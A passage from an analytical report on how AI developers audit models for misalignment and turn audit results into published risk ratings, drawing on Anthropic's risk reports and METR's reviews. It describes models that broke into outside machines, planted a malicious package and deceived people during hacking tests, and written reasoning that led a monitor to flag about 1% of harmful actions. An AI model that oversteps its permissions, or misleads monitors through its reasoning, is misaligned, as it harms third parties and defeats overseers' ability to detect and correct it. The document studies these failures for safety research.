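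None of this suggests a hidden goal. Anthropic found in its own four incidents no aims beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide evidence. As in the credential search, the models took excessive steps to finish a task.

### Why the audits gave no warning

Anthropic cites the credential search as an earlier, milder example of recklessness. It also mentions Claude Fable 5, which called price-fixing unethical and then found reasons to do it in a simulated business. But Anthropic admits that its pre-release auditing did not reveal misalignment as severe as that in the break-ins.

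The auditors missed the problem because none of their tests was a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. When Anthropic later built such a test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or deceiving a person, in 82% of 150 runs. At that rate, two runs would have had a 97% chance of exposing the problem. Interpretability tools could not have made up for the missing test, because they can only be used to analyze what a test elicits.

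The 82% rate is probably higher than a fixed test would give, because the automated auditor actively provokes misbehaviour. The new test is also a simulation, so models that conclude they are in one are correct.

Anthropic had also not been measuring the most worrying tendency, which it calls biased reasoning, where the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. After the incidents, it tested older models, going back to Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, on a dozen scenarios designed to bring out this tendency. All the older models except Mythos Preview averaged worse than Mythos 5, though earlier audits had missed the problem.

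In one case the audit did find a difference between two versions of a model, Mythos 5, but Anthropic discounted it. Only one version had been trained on tasks that rewarded it for accepting failure instead of getting round an obstacle. The version without that training scored slightly worse on alignment, but the gap was no larger than Anthropic had seen between earlier training runs. Employees found this version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now thinks that removing the tasks was a mistake and probably made Mythos 5 more misaligned. In a later experiment, a version trained on a broader set of such tasks averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

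Newer models took severely harmful actions less often than Mythos 5 on the new test. Claude Opus 5 did so in 31% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. But Opus 4.7, which actually attacked a company, had a rate of only 22%, so these figures are not low enough to rule out another incident. The September system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the newer models still sometimes reason in this biased way, though significantly less often than older ones.

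Anthropic's simulation of the Hugging Face attack is more informative in one respect, because it includes a model that was expected to fail. None of the eight production models attacked, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flawed tasks attacked in 38% of runs. The test can therefore detect at least one model that would attack, although Anthropic made that model's misalignment unusually strong.

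Outside checks have so far added little. Anthropic's agreement with METR covers an initial eight weeks and gives it wide access to transcripts and staff, but METR does not appear to have published any findings on the incidents. A METR report of November 5 comes from a separate investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Writing for METR in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of Anthropic's August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report, so they could not check its audits against the underlying transcripts.

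### Written reasoning that misleads monitors

After the incidents, Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught them. New monitors, which are built to detect sandbox escapes and can stop a session, reliably caught them. A separate monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards would have caught Opus 4.7 but probably would have missed Mythos 5. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it relied on the model's written reasoning that the targets were simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%.

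Removing the reasoning does not always help. The same monitor caught the internal research model only because that model wrote about the harm it had noticed. A developer would do better to run the monitor with and without the reasoning and investigate if either run raises an alarm, although this would produce more false alarms.

Unreleased models may mislead monitors more seriously than released ones. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports anonymous claims that some unreleased models hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" for human monitors. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates contributed to the article as a whole, but it is unclear how many had seen such reasoning themselves.

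Writing down less reasoning is also different from writing a cover story. A model that writes down less may simply have become better at solving problems without doing so, while a cover story implies that the text serves to deceive. Deception can also be hard to distinguish from an honest mistake. Mythos 5's reasoning defeated a monitor, for example, yet Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

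If the sources are right, written reasoning will lose value as evidence fastest at the companies that depend on it most. That would strengthen the case for tools that read activations, but Anthropic's results on Mythos 5 suggest that these tools can't yet determine whether a model believes what it writes. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that the company may slow down or hold back, but did not confirm or deny the claims about hidden reasoning in that statement.

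### The absence of a catastrophe

No AI model is known to have caused a catastrophe, but this is only weak evidence that none of them is misaligned. In the running example, a misaligned model has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe once deployed. If a model is retired without having caused one, the probability that it was misaligned falls only from 10% to 9.5%.

A long record without a catastrophe is more informative if the models share a cause of misalignment. Suppose there is a 10% chance that 20 successive models share a flaw that gives each an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. If all 20 are retired without causing one, the probability of the flaw falls to 3.8%. But a clean record is least informative about misaligned models that hold back until they are more capable. In that case, each of the 20 may have had only a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the probability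 of the flaw falls only to 9.8%.

The 2026 incidents also show that behaviour can be rare overall but common under certain conditions. Four incidents occurred in about 481 million transcripts, or one in 120 million. The rate was low more because few transcripts combined a hacking task, an open internet connection and no permitted way to succeed than because the models were restrained. If such conditions became ten times as common, we should expect about ten times as many incidents from the same models.

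Luck also limited the damage. Anthropic believes that all 15 machines that installed Mythos 5's package belonged to security companies checking new software in isolation. The internal research model stopped attacking when it recognised a real company, but in Anthropic's replays of that moment, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each set of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would stop within 100 actions 43% of the time. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might have continued indefinitely.

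A model could also deliberately misbehave so rarely that testers would be unlikely to see it. Anthropic tested this ability by asking Mythos Preview to take a harmless action 1% of the time, which should produce about 40 cases in 4,000 attempts. The model never took the action when it had to find its own source of randomness. It did so twice when the prompt included a random identifier, and 18 times when the prompt explained how to make a random choice. This result makes deliberate, randomly timed misbehaviour less worrying for models like Mythos Preview. But a model doesn't need randomness if it misbehaves only in unusual situations, and such situations triggered all four break-ins.

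## How have developers turned audit findings into published risk ratings?

Between October 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from misalignment in its own models four times. Each rating is a short phrase, such as "very low", that summarizes a long argument. Part of the evidence comes from alignment audits, and a small part of the audit evidence comes from interpretability. The evidence from outside the audits consists of arguments about how Anthropic trains its models, what they can do and how closely staff monitor them.

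| Assessment | Main models | Rating | Risk pathways |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 (pilot) | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible | 9 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | 8 |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models | 6 |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and Model 2, an unreleased internal model | Low | 8 |

Anthropic had not released Mythos Preview to the general public, so the shorter April list leaves out harm that would come through outside users, such as other AI developers and governments.

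### From the pilot to four claims

Bowman and colleagues wrote the pilot as practice for a requirement that Anthropic's safety policy would apply to later models. They called it a risk report rather than a safety case because the latter might imply that the risk was below a level set in advance, and they wanted only to describe the level they saw. A developer that sets no limit beforehand can publish whatever level it finds, and readers have to decide whether that level is acceptable.

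Bowman and colleagues were "moderately confident" that Opus 4 had no consistent, coherent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without detection. They thought these two points were not enough, so they also examined individual pathways to harm. The usual plan had been to argue for safety from a model's lack of ability, its alignment or the controls around it. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) judged this plan inadequate for today's models, which can already "do a lot of quite scary things" without monitoring. The analysis took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people.

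Interpretability can't have contributed much to the pilot, because Anthropic (2025) relied largely on evidence up to August 20, 2025, and the company first used interpretability in a pre-release audit a month later, on a different model.

For Opus 4.6, in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 2026, the company organised its argument around four claims:

1. Models trained by its current methods are relatively unlikely to have dangerous, coherent misaligned goals.
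2. Its alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.
3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment.
4. The model is too limited in unwritten reasoning and long-term planning to do ambitious harm easily under the existing safeguards.

The first three claims correspond closely to the parts of Bayes' rule. Claim 1 is about the prior, Claim 2 gives the audit's result, and Claim 3 is about the audit's sensitivity. Anthropic considered none of these three sufficient by itself. Claim 4 is about what would happen if the model were misaligned after all.

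Anthropic supported the low prior mainly with the record of earlier models. It had deployed Opus 4.5 widely without seeing warning signs, and it considered the new model similar in training and ability. It also gave Opus 4.5 the code for its reinforcement-learning environments and asked it to score each from 0 to 100 on how much the environment might encourage power-seeking or broad ambitions. None scored above 18. Anthropic warned that it could not apply the argument from earlier models to every future model, because the argument works only when the predecessor is similar, not much less capable and already well studied.

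The February argument uses interpretability in three places, always as secondary evidence. Under Claim 1, Anthropic says that the "limited amount" of interpretability work on recent models gives further reassurance that they were not hiding their goals. Under Claim 2, interpretability is one of several kinds of evidence, along with simulated scenarios, monitoring of pilot use and external testing. Under Claim 3, Anthropic describes its interpretability investigations as exploratory.

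### METR's disagreement over sensitivity

METR reviewed the February assessment with access to the unredacted text and asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It also found "significant" problems with the reasoning behind Claims 1, 3 and 4, meaning problems that created real uncertainty about a claim without affecting the overall conclusion.

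METR accepted Claim 2, which states only that the assessment found nothing. It mainly disagreed about how much that result meant. The assessment relied heavily on artificial scenarios, and Anthropic had not analysed in depth how the model's awareness of being tested might affect its behaviour. METR also pointed to low-severity misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, which suggested that similar behaviour might remain undetected. METR said it was "uncertain" about Claim 3, that the model could not hide misaligned goals.

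METR did not put a number on the audit's sensitivity. In the running example, lowering it from 80% to 50% raises the probability of misalignment after a clean audit from 2.3% to 5.5%. If a misaligned model has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the risk of catastrophe rises from about 0.1% to about 0.3%. A reviewer could reasonably call both figures "very low", and so could have serious doubts about an audit and still endorse the rating.

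A smaller complaint was that Anthropic had not said what frequency or kind of misbehaviour would be compatible with dangerous goals. Without at least a rough answer, the likelihood ratio for the misbehaviour it observed is unknown, so nobody can do this calculation with real numbers.

METR's other major objection was to the evidence that the model's abilities were limited. Anthropic relied mainly on a small survey of its employees to show that Opus 4.6 could not work autonomously at a dangerous level, and METR doubted that a survey would reliably catch new abilities as they emerged. The tests of whether the model could disguise its reasoning had not used extra training to bring out its best performance. Claims 3 and 4 both depend on the model's abilities being limited in these ways.

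METR also thought that Claim 1 focused too much on reinforcement learning, because misalignment could arise in pretraining or supervised fine-tuning as well. It judged, partly from private information, that Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 differed too much for the older model's record to provide strong assurance.

METR agreed with the rating, but would have been less confident in it if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. No audit before deployment could have provided that evidence. But whether incidents come to light depends on how hard people look for them. In September, Anthropic disclosed that an early version of the same model had broken into a third party's machine during a test.

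METR noticed that the model's written reasoning often excused incomplete work, for instance by calling it "directionally correct" or "expected", and suspected that the model tended to obscure problems from a monitor. This was one of METR's minor points, but it looks more important in hindsight because it resembles the biased reasoning that Anthropic began to measure only after the break-ins.

Anthropic privately gave METR some answers that were not in the published February assessment. Anthropic had reported there that the scan of training environments failed to run on a small minority of them. METR downgraded its concern after learning that this minority was 4% and that people had checked that these environments did not look worse than the rest. Anthropic also told METR that a test of whether Opus 4.6 could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the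 model was probably worse at this than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments contained errors nobody had caught.

Anthropic's next assessment addressed several of the same points, though the company may have already planned some of the changes. The assessment listed pretraining as a possible source of misalignment, gave less weight to the record of earlier models, and included experiments that suppressed evaluation awareness.

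A second METR review had a more visible effect. In May, METR (2026) examined a different section of Anthropic's company-wide February report, on the risk from models that automate research. METR published its original review and an updated one that covers changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public text.

### Attempt and success

In April, Anthropic organised its assessment of Mythos Preview around two questions, which it calls pillars. The alignment pillar is whether the model would attempt one of the listed harmful actions, and the monitoring and security pillar is whether an attempt would succeed. Anthropic assessed each pillar separately, then applied both to each pathway.

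The alignment pillar draws on the alignment audit, pilot use inside the company, checks on training data and environments, experience with earlier models, and tests of covert capabilities (the model's ability to act or reason without detection). The other pillar also draws on the covert capability tests, along with the design, coverage and effectiveness of the monitoring and security systems.

Mythos Preview could be both the best-aligned model Anthropic had released and the riskiest, because risk depends on how likely a model is to attempt serious harm and how likely it is to succeed. Suppose an older model has a 2% chance of attempting serious harm and a 10% chance of succeeding if it does, for a total risk of 0.2%. If a newer model is half as likely to try but three times as likely to succeed, the total rises to 0.3%, even though an audit of alignment alone would show an improvement.

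An audit is most needed for sources of misalignment that may leave no signs in the data from post-training. Anthropic lists five possible sources. Two should leave signs: direct rewards for bad behaviour, and rewards for a narrow fault that spreads into other kinds of misbehaviour. The other three may not: the model may keep a bad habit from pretraining, learn one from data in which each example looks harmless, or reason in misaligned ways that nobody can detect and deliberately produce harmless-looking data.

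Anthropic expects the first two of these hidden sources to be less severe because it sees no reason for the resulting misbehaviour to be strategic or covert. The last source is scheming, which monitoring of the training data would miss by definition, so the assessment depends more on the audit and on evidence that the model lacks the ability to hide.

The prior had also become harder to defend. Capability increased more from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview than it had between earlier models, so Anthropic gave less weight to earlier models' good record. In both February and April, it cited the limited interpretability work on recent models as extra reassurance, in almost the same words.

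Anthropic kept its risk rating at "very low" even though its audit failed to detect the evasive model organism, but said the risk was higher than before. It disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, which it considered tolerable at this level of capability but not for more capable models. It also said it saw an achievable path to significant improvement. Three days after publication, it clarified that it meant improvement on failures like those already found in Mythos Preview, not on all future alignment risks.

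### The August breakdown

Anthropic's August report defines misalignment as a property of a particular computation in a particular context. A computation counts as misaligned if it could influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or inconsistent with the model's constitution (Anthropic's statement of the model's intended values). Anthropic adds that fully understanding a computation might require interpretability tools that do not exist yet. Current audits can therefore observe only part of what the definition covers.

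The quantity that Anthropic wants to estimate is the expected catastrophic harm from misaligned computations, after safeguards have prevented what they can. It treats two parts of this separately and argues that each is low. One is harm from misalignment that somebody engineered on purpose, and the other is harm through pathways not on its list of eight. It then divides the remaining "covered" risk into three kinds:

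- known misalignment, which Anthropic has reason to think exists
- unknown severe misalignment that is pervasive
- unknown severe misalignment that is context-dependent

Each kind contributes a product of three factors. Let L be the likelihood that this kind of misalignment occurs, H the expected catastrophic harm if it does, and U the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Then

covered risk = L(known) × H(known) × U(known)
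+ L(pervasive) × H(pervasive) × U(pervasive)
+ L(context) × H(context) × U(context)

Anthropic rates most of the factors in words and supports them with numbered claims.

| Kind of misalignment | Likelihood, L | Harm if it occurs, H | Share not prevented, U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has observed it | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No separate claim | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
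| Unknown, context-dependent | Low when combined with harm (Claim 4) | Low when combined with likelihood (Claim 4) | Low (Claim 5) |

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the document, TheZvi (2026) calls the breakdown into factors an accounting identity, meaning that it is true by definition. All the uncertainty is therefore in the factors, and TheZvi doubts that anyone knows how to measure them.

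An alignment audit mostly informs L(pervasive), which Anthropic rates very low for four reasons. Earlier models showed no severe pervasive misalignment, such misalignment seems hard to produce by accident, it would probably have appeared during training, and the alignment assessment found none. Anthropic has been less sure of the second reason since the Hugging Face incident. Interpretability is only part of the assessment behind the fourth. TheZvi finds some reassurance about evaluation awareness in the assessment's natural language autoencoder.

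The audit provides less evidence about L(context), for which Anthropic makes similar arguments with less confidence. TheZvi doubts that context-dependent misalignment is much less dangerous, because the context might be that the model is confident it isn't being tested or has a great deal to gain. U depends on monitoring and security, so an audit can inform it only indirectly, by showing what behaviour the safeguards have to catch.

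When auditors find a problem, some misalignment moves from the unknown terms of the risk estimate to the known one. Anthropic judges the expected harm from known misalignment to be low because the models seem to misbehave to finish their tasks, so a worrying discovery can leave the calculated risk almost unchanged. That is reasonable if the discovery fully explains the behaviour. But if it also reveals that earlier audits had a blind spot, as the break-ins did, the estimates for the unknown terms should rise.

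TheZvi also objects to the claim that the eight pathways are sufficient. Having an answer for every danger on a list is weak evidence about dangers not on it, especially if the same people wrote both the list and the answers. TheZvi also thinks the pathways focus too much on deliberate harm, whereas much of the harm in the Hugging Face incident was incidental.

### Why so much depends on covert capabilities

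Claim 1 in the August report is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It is not a factor in the formula, but several factors depend on it, because finding no sign of misaligned reasoning or actions is good evidence of their absence only if the model cannot hide them. Anthropic acknowledges that if Claim 1 is false, many of its other claims fail as well.

This claim is similar to one about Opus 4.6 on which METR had said it was uncertain. The evidence for the current claim is mostly behavioural. In tests, the models are bad at reasoning without writing it down, leaving things out of their written reasoning, disguising actions and choosing rare moments to act. TheZvi thinks the claim is probably true for now but notes a circularity, since a model with strong covert capabilities might also recognise these tests and hide its ability. Anthropic lists the possibility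 that it is wrong about covert capabilities among its concerns.

A hypothetical example shows how much the risk estimate depends on Claim 1. Suppose the prior probability of severe pervasive misalignment is 10%. A misaligned model would show warning signs 95% of the time if it lacked strong covert capabilities, but only 10% of the time if it had them. A model without this misalignment would show them 5% of the time. If no warning sign appears, the probability of misalignment is 0.6% if the model certainly lacks strong covert capabilities, 9.5% if it certainly has them, and about 1.6% if there is a 10% chance that it has them.

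Now suppose that safeguards would fail to prevent 20% of the harm from a misaligned model without covert capabilities and 80% of the harm from one with them. With the original 10% chance of covert capabilities, the average is 26%. Multiplying this by 1.6% gives about 0.4%, which must then be multiplied by the harm.

That figure is too low. A misaligned model that has shown no warning sign has a two-in-three chance of having covert capabilities, because models with those capabilities are the most likely to escape notice. Safeguards then fail to prevent 60% of the harm, and the product is about 0.9%, more than twice the original figure. The formula is correct only if each factor is conditional on the ones before it. TheZvi makes the same objection to Claim 6 without the arithmetic, arguing that any pervasive misalignment that remains unknown has by definition escaped detection, so safeguards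 are unlikely to have dealt with it.

Claim 5 depends on covert capabilities in a similar way. For reversible harm from internal use, Anthropic argues that a model would probably need many attempts, that many of these would be monitored, and that the company would notice at least one and respond. If monitors have an independent 10% chance of noticing each of 30 attempts, their chance of noticing at least one is 96%, but this falls to 26% if the chance per attempt is only 1%. Because diffuse sandbagging on safety research is harder to detect, Anthropic addresses it in a separate argument.

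Recent experience makes it harder to assume that Anthropic would notice. TheZvi points out that the company found the first three break-ins only when events at OpenAI prompted a search.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic published the new rating on August 14 in a report covering events up to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). TheZvi writes that the argument still leads to the conclusion that the covered risk is very low. But Anthropic raised the rating to low because it had become less certain of the argument.

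The uncertainty increased because of events after the period that the report covers. In its September system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributes the increase to recent disclosures about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. It had disclosed the first three break-ins on July 30, and the UK AI Security Institute disclosed its own incident with Mythos 5 on August 4. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) shows that the company was still analysing these incidents on August 31. The rating therefore came before Anthropic's September reassessment of the break-ins.

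Developers can reasonably raise a rating because of uncertainty alone. Suppose the risk is 0.01% if the argument is sound and 1% if it is not. If the chance that the argument is unsound rises from 1% to 10%, the overall risk rises from about 0.02% to 0.11%, even though none of the individual claims has changed.

There may have been a second reason. TheZvi reads the claim about deliberately engineered misalignment as rating that part of the risk "low". If that reading is right, the overall rating could not have been "very low", because the total risk cannot be smaller than one of its parts.

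The phrases are hard to compare because they have no stated probability or time period. In the August table, the known term is the product of a high likelihood, low harm and a low share not prevented. If "high" means nearly certain, the product is about 1% when "low" means one in ten and about 0.01% when "low" means one in a hundred.

Anthropic does not use rating words consistently either. Its company-wide report of February 2026 rated the risk from misalignment as "very low but not negligible", the risk from automated research as "very low", and the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons as "low" with substantial uncertainty, but summarised all its priority risks as "low". The report uses "catastrophic" in its plain meaning, gives existential threats and the fundamental destabilisation of global systems as examples, and sets no numerical threshold.

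The February report distinguishes between marginal and absolute risk. Marginal risk is what Anthropic's systems add to the risks from other developers, and absolute risk is what the whole industry would impose if every developer had similar models and practices. A company can have a low marginal risk simply because its competitors are just as dangerous, so readers need both ratings.

Such broad categories can hide real changes. Between February and April, Anthropic concluded that the risk from its models had risen, but still rated it "very low". An interpretability audit that halved the estimated probability of misalignment would probably not have changed the published rating.

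### Outside review

Since April 29, 2026, Anthropic's safety policy has allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern the company, to request an external review of a risk report and to approve the reviewer. TheZvi notes that the Trust had not asked for one in August and thinks it should next time.

In its October review of the August report, METR could not check the audits against the underlying transcripts. This limits the review when the dispute is about sensitivity, because someone who reads only the report can test whether the conclusions follow from the evidence, but not whether the auditors overlooked something in the transcripts.

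The August report also includes a review by Claude. According to TheZvi, the review raised the concern that developers who know what an audit will measure tend to manage their models to do well on it, which Anthropic had largely dismissed. The criticism is useful, but a review of Claude models by Claude is not independent evidence that they are safe.

### OpenAI's layered safeguards

OpenAI's changes after the Hugging Face incident, described earlier, are mostly rules about when to test, monitor or stop a model. They include an alignment evaluation before internal use, monitoring during training and after release, and a 30-minute limit for showing that a severe alert is false.

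In terms of Anthropic's two pillars, only OpenAI's evaluation mainly tests whether a model would attempt harm. The other layers are meant to stop an attempt from succeeding, and they can help even if the evaluation has missed the misalignment. But several layers can fail for the same reason, because a model whose written reasoning misrepresents what it is doing could pass the evaluation and also mislead the monitor. All of these layers depend on behavioural evidence, including written reasoning, and OpenAI has not said that it uses interpretability in any of them.

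Outsiders can ask whether OpenAI followed a rule, such as the 30-minute limit, but they still have to work out how much risk remains when everyone follows the rules. Anthropic gives its own judgement of the remaining risk, but in words too vague for later events to prove wrong. Outsiders could at least observe OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, whereas Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low" did not commit it to withholding any model.

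## What evidence would justify the assumptions?

An estimate of risk after an audit rests on six assumptions: the prior, the audit's sensitivity, its false-alarm rate, how much its errors overlap with those of other tests, how the developer responds to a flag, and how much harm a missed model would do. Researchers could measure sensitivity and the false-alarm rate by running audits on many more models with known faults, and developers could measure their own response with drills. The prior and the harm depend mostly on expert judgement, which is weaker evidence, though researchers can still collect it carefully and score it.

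### How many test models?

If an audit catches a share s of misaligned models, the chance that it catches n of them in a row is sⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that s is at least 95%, testers need 59 detections without a miss, because a worse audit would achieve that less than 5% of the time (0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%). To claim that s is at least 99%, with the same confidence, they need 299. If the audit misses any models, testers need more detections.

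| Claim, with 95% confidence | Models needed, no misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity at least 80% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The same numbers apply to false alarms. An audit that flags none of 59 sound models supports a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, and a claim of at most 1% takes 299. (These are one-sided limits. The intervals given earlier for auditing games allow for error in both directions, so they are somewhat wider.)

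A very good audit can fail such a strict test. An audit with a true sensitivity of 99% would catch all 59 models only 55% of the time. If the testers use 93 models and allow one miss, the same audit would pass 76% of the time. They have to fix the number of models and the number of allowed misses beforehand, because a team that adds models after each miss until the audit passes will overstate its confidence.

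All these figures assume that the cases are independent and resemble the misaligned models a developer might produce. Variants of one model organism provide much less evidence than the same number of separate organisms. *AuditBench* has 56 models, four for each of 14 behaviours. Identifying all 56 would support a success rate of at least 94.8% if the models were independent, but only 81% if the four versions of each behaviour always succeeded or failed together. With a correlation of 0.5 between versions, the 56 models are equivalent to about 22 independent ones, and the supported rate is at least 87%. Anthropic had the same problem when it questioned Mythos 5 at many points in the session where the model uploaded a malicious package. Answers from the same point were highly correlated, so collecting more of them would have added very little precision.

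Testing an audit on more models does not make those models more like the dangerous ones it is meant to detect. If we keep the earlier 20% chance that the audit is blind to dangerous models, a measured sensitivity of 95% gives an overall chance of detection of only 76% (0.8 × 0.95).

For now, developers have only the small auditing games, and the right number to take from them depends on its use. For a single update by Bayes' rule, a developer needs its average estimate of the sensitivity, not the lowest plausible value. If it starts by treating every sensitivity from zero to 100% as equally likely, the average after c catches in n attempts is

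(c + 1) / (n + 2)

The audit that caught three saboteurs out of three therefore has an estimated detection rate of 80%, the figure in the running example. The lower limit from the same result, with 95% confidence, is 37%. The 80% figure is a defensible best guess for models like those saboteurs, which nobody had trained to hide, but a developer that has to prove its audit works can claim only 37%. With a 37% detection rate and the usual 10% prior and 5% false-alarm rate, a clean result leaves a 6.9% chance of misalignment, compared with 2.3% at the 80% rate.

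### Designing the study

A separate team should build the organisms and tell the auditors nothing about how. The builders should give each organism a different aim. They should also use several training methods, because interpretability tools work much better on some kinds of organism than on others. Before the study starts, they need to confirm that every organism misbehaves under the intended conditions. Otherwise, an auditor who correctly found nothing would be marked as having missed something.

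The controls should include sound models that the builders have fine-tuned by the same methods to have harmless habits, because an auditor could otherwise score well just by detecting the fine-tuning. They should also include models without this added fine-tuning, because most of a developer's own candidates would not have it. The auditors should not know how many models are misaligned, because if they know that half are, they will flag about half.

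Each auditor reports a probability of misalignment for every model and describes any hidden aim. Before anyone sees the models, the researchers record how high a probability counts as a flag, which descriptions count as correct, and what results they expect. Without this record, they might count a vague finding like "seems to want more engagement" as a detection if the model turns out to be misaligned, and dismiss it as noise if not.

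To learn what interpretability adds, the researchers run every audit twice, once with behavioural tests alone and once with access to the model's internals as well. A human auditor would begin a second audit of the same model already knowing about it from the first, so the researchers randomly assign different people to the two versions of the audit, or use new copies of an AI agent. Both versions get the same number of hours, so that the comparison accounts for the time spent using the extra tools.

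Only models on which the two versions of the audit disagree can help show that one version is better. Suppose the interpretability version catches six models that the behavioural version misses, and the behavioural version catches none that the interpretability version misses. If neither version were better, all six disagreements would favour the same version about 3% of the time. The largest average gain on any group in *AuditBench* was 6.7 percentage points. With a gain of that size, a study would need about 90 models to expect six such disagreements, and more if the behavioural version sometimes caught a model that the interpretability version missed.

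The audits would take a manageable amount of time. The first phase of the sandbagging game took 160 person-hours for five models. At that pace, auditing 59 misaligned models and 59 controls would take about 3,800 hours. Running every audit twice would take about 7,600, or roughly four years of one person's work. The auditor who caught the saboteurs needed only two hours for five models, after an agent had produced the transcripts. It may be much harder to build 59 misaligned models that are truly different from one another.

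### Overlap with other tests

To measure what interpretability adds, researchers need model organisms that behavioural tests miss. If those tests catch 60% of the organisms, researchers must start with about 148 to have 59 that pass. If the tests catch 90%, they must start with 590. Better behavioural tests therefore leave less for interpretability to find and increase the number of organisms needed to measure what it adds.

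A shared blind spot is even harder to measure, because it concerns kinds of misalignment that nobody thought to include. The best approximation is to have outsiders invent kinds that the tools' builders have never seen, then count how many the tools cannot detect at all. If the tools detect at least some cases of each of 14 new kinds, the testers can claim with 95% confidence that the tools completely miss fewer than about 20% of such kinds. Claiming less than 1% would require the same result for 299 kinds, far more than anyone has described. No study of realistic size could therefore rule out a shared blind spot firmly enough to support the 0.1% probability of misalignment considered earlier.

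Until somebody runs such studies, a developer can calculate its result twice, once assuming the two methods' errors are independent and once assuming they overlap completely, and publish both figures.

### Drills and red teams

A developer can use unannounced drills to measure how it responds to a flag. Somebody plants a realistic finding, and an observer records whether it reaches a person with the power to stop the work, whether that person acts, and how long the response takes. Fourteen drills without a failure would support a claim that the company handles at least 80% of true flags properly. If half the planted findings came only from the model's internals, such as a suspicious probe score, the drills would also test Redwood Research's prediction that such evidence rarely leads to costly action.

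The drills do not show whether retraining removes a planted aim. To test this, the builders of the model organisms could give the developer some that an audit had flagged, let the developer retrain them, and then check for the planted aim under conditions only the builders know. The share of organisms in which retraining had actually removed the aim would be a first measurement of g, the least known quantity in the earlier discussion of training a model to pass.

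Records of real alerts can be used instead of drills. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions. But a count of incidents isn't enough to calculate a response rate. The logs would also have to include the alerts that staff handled well and those they wrongly dismissed.

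The harm from a misaligned model that an audit misses depends partly on whether monitoring and security would stop it, and people can test that by playing the part of the model. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and published the results in March 2026. In October, METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out by a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. This is strong evidence that attempts would not always fail, but it does not show what share would succeed.

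Anthropic also does not know how often the opportunities for misbehavior in its simulated hacking exercise arise in real use. It could estimate this by searching a random sample of internal transcripts for impossible tasks and unclear permissions, whether or not the model misbehaved. The last step, from a successful act of sabotage to a catastrophe, has no observed frequency on which to base an estimate.

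### The prior

Measuring the prior would require many models, trained by realistic methods, whose aims researchers could later establish for certain. Even if 20 earlier models were all certainly sound and a new model were a random draw from the same population, that record would support only a prior below about 14%. Supporting a prior below 1% would take 299 models. A new model is also usually more capable than the ones before it, so it is not a random draw.

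The record of earlier models is weaker evidence than it appears, because the belief that they were sound comes largely from earlier audits and monitoring. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 report, notes that the argument from earlier models depends on the assumption that Anthropic would have detected severe misalignment in them. A developer that uses the same confidence in its detection methods both to lower the prior and to interpret the new audit is counting that confidence twice.

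Researchers could train many small models under slightly flawed conditions and count how many become misaligned. This would show what a given flaw tends to produce, but not how often a developer introduces the flaw without noticing, which remains a matter of judgement. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends Bayesian methods for this situation, using an expert's belief as the prior and updating it with limited test data.

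How much an expert's estimate changes depends on how firmly the expert holds it. Suppose two experts both put the chance of misalignment at 10%, the first as if she had seen one misaligned model in 10, and the second as if he had seen 10 in 100. After both see 20 more models that are known to be sound, the first expert's estimate falls to 1 in 30, or 3.3%, and the second's only to 10 in 120, or 8.3%. Anyone who collects expert opinion therefore has to ask how uncertain the experts are, as well as for their best guesses.

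### Asking experts and keeping score

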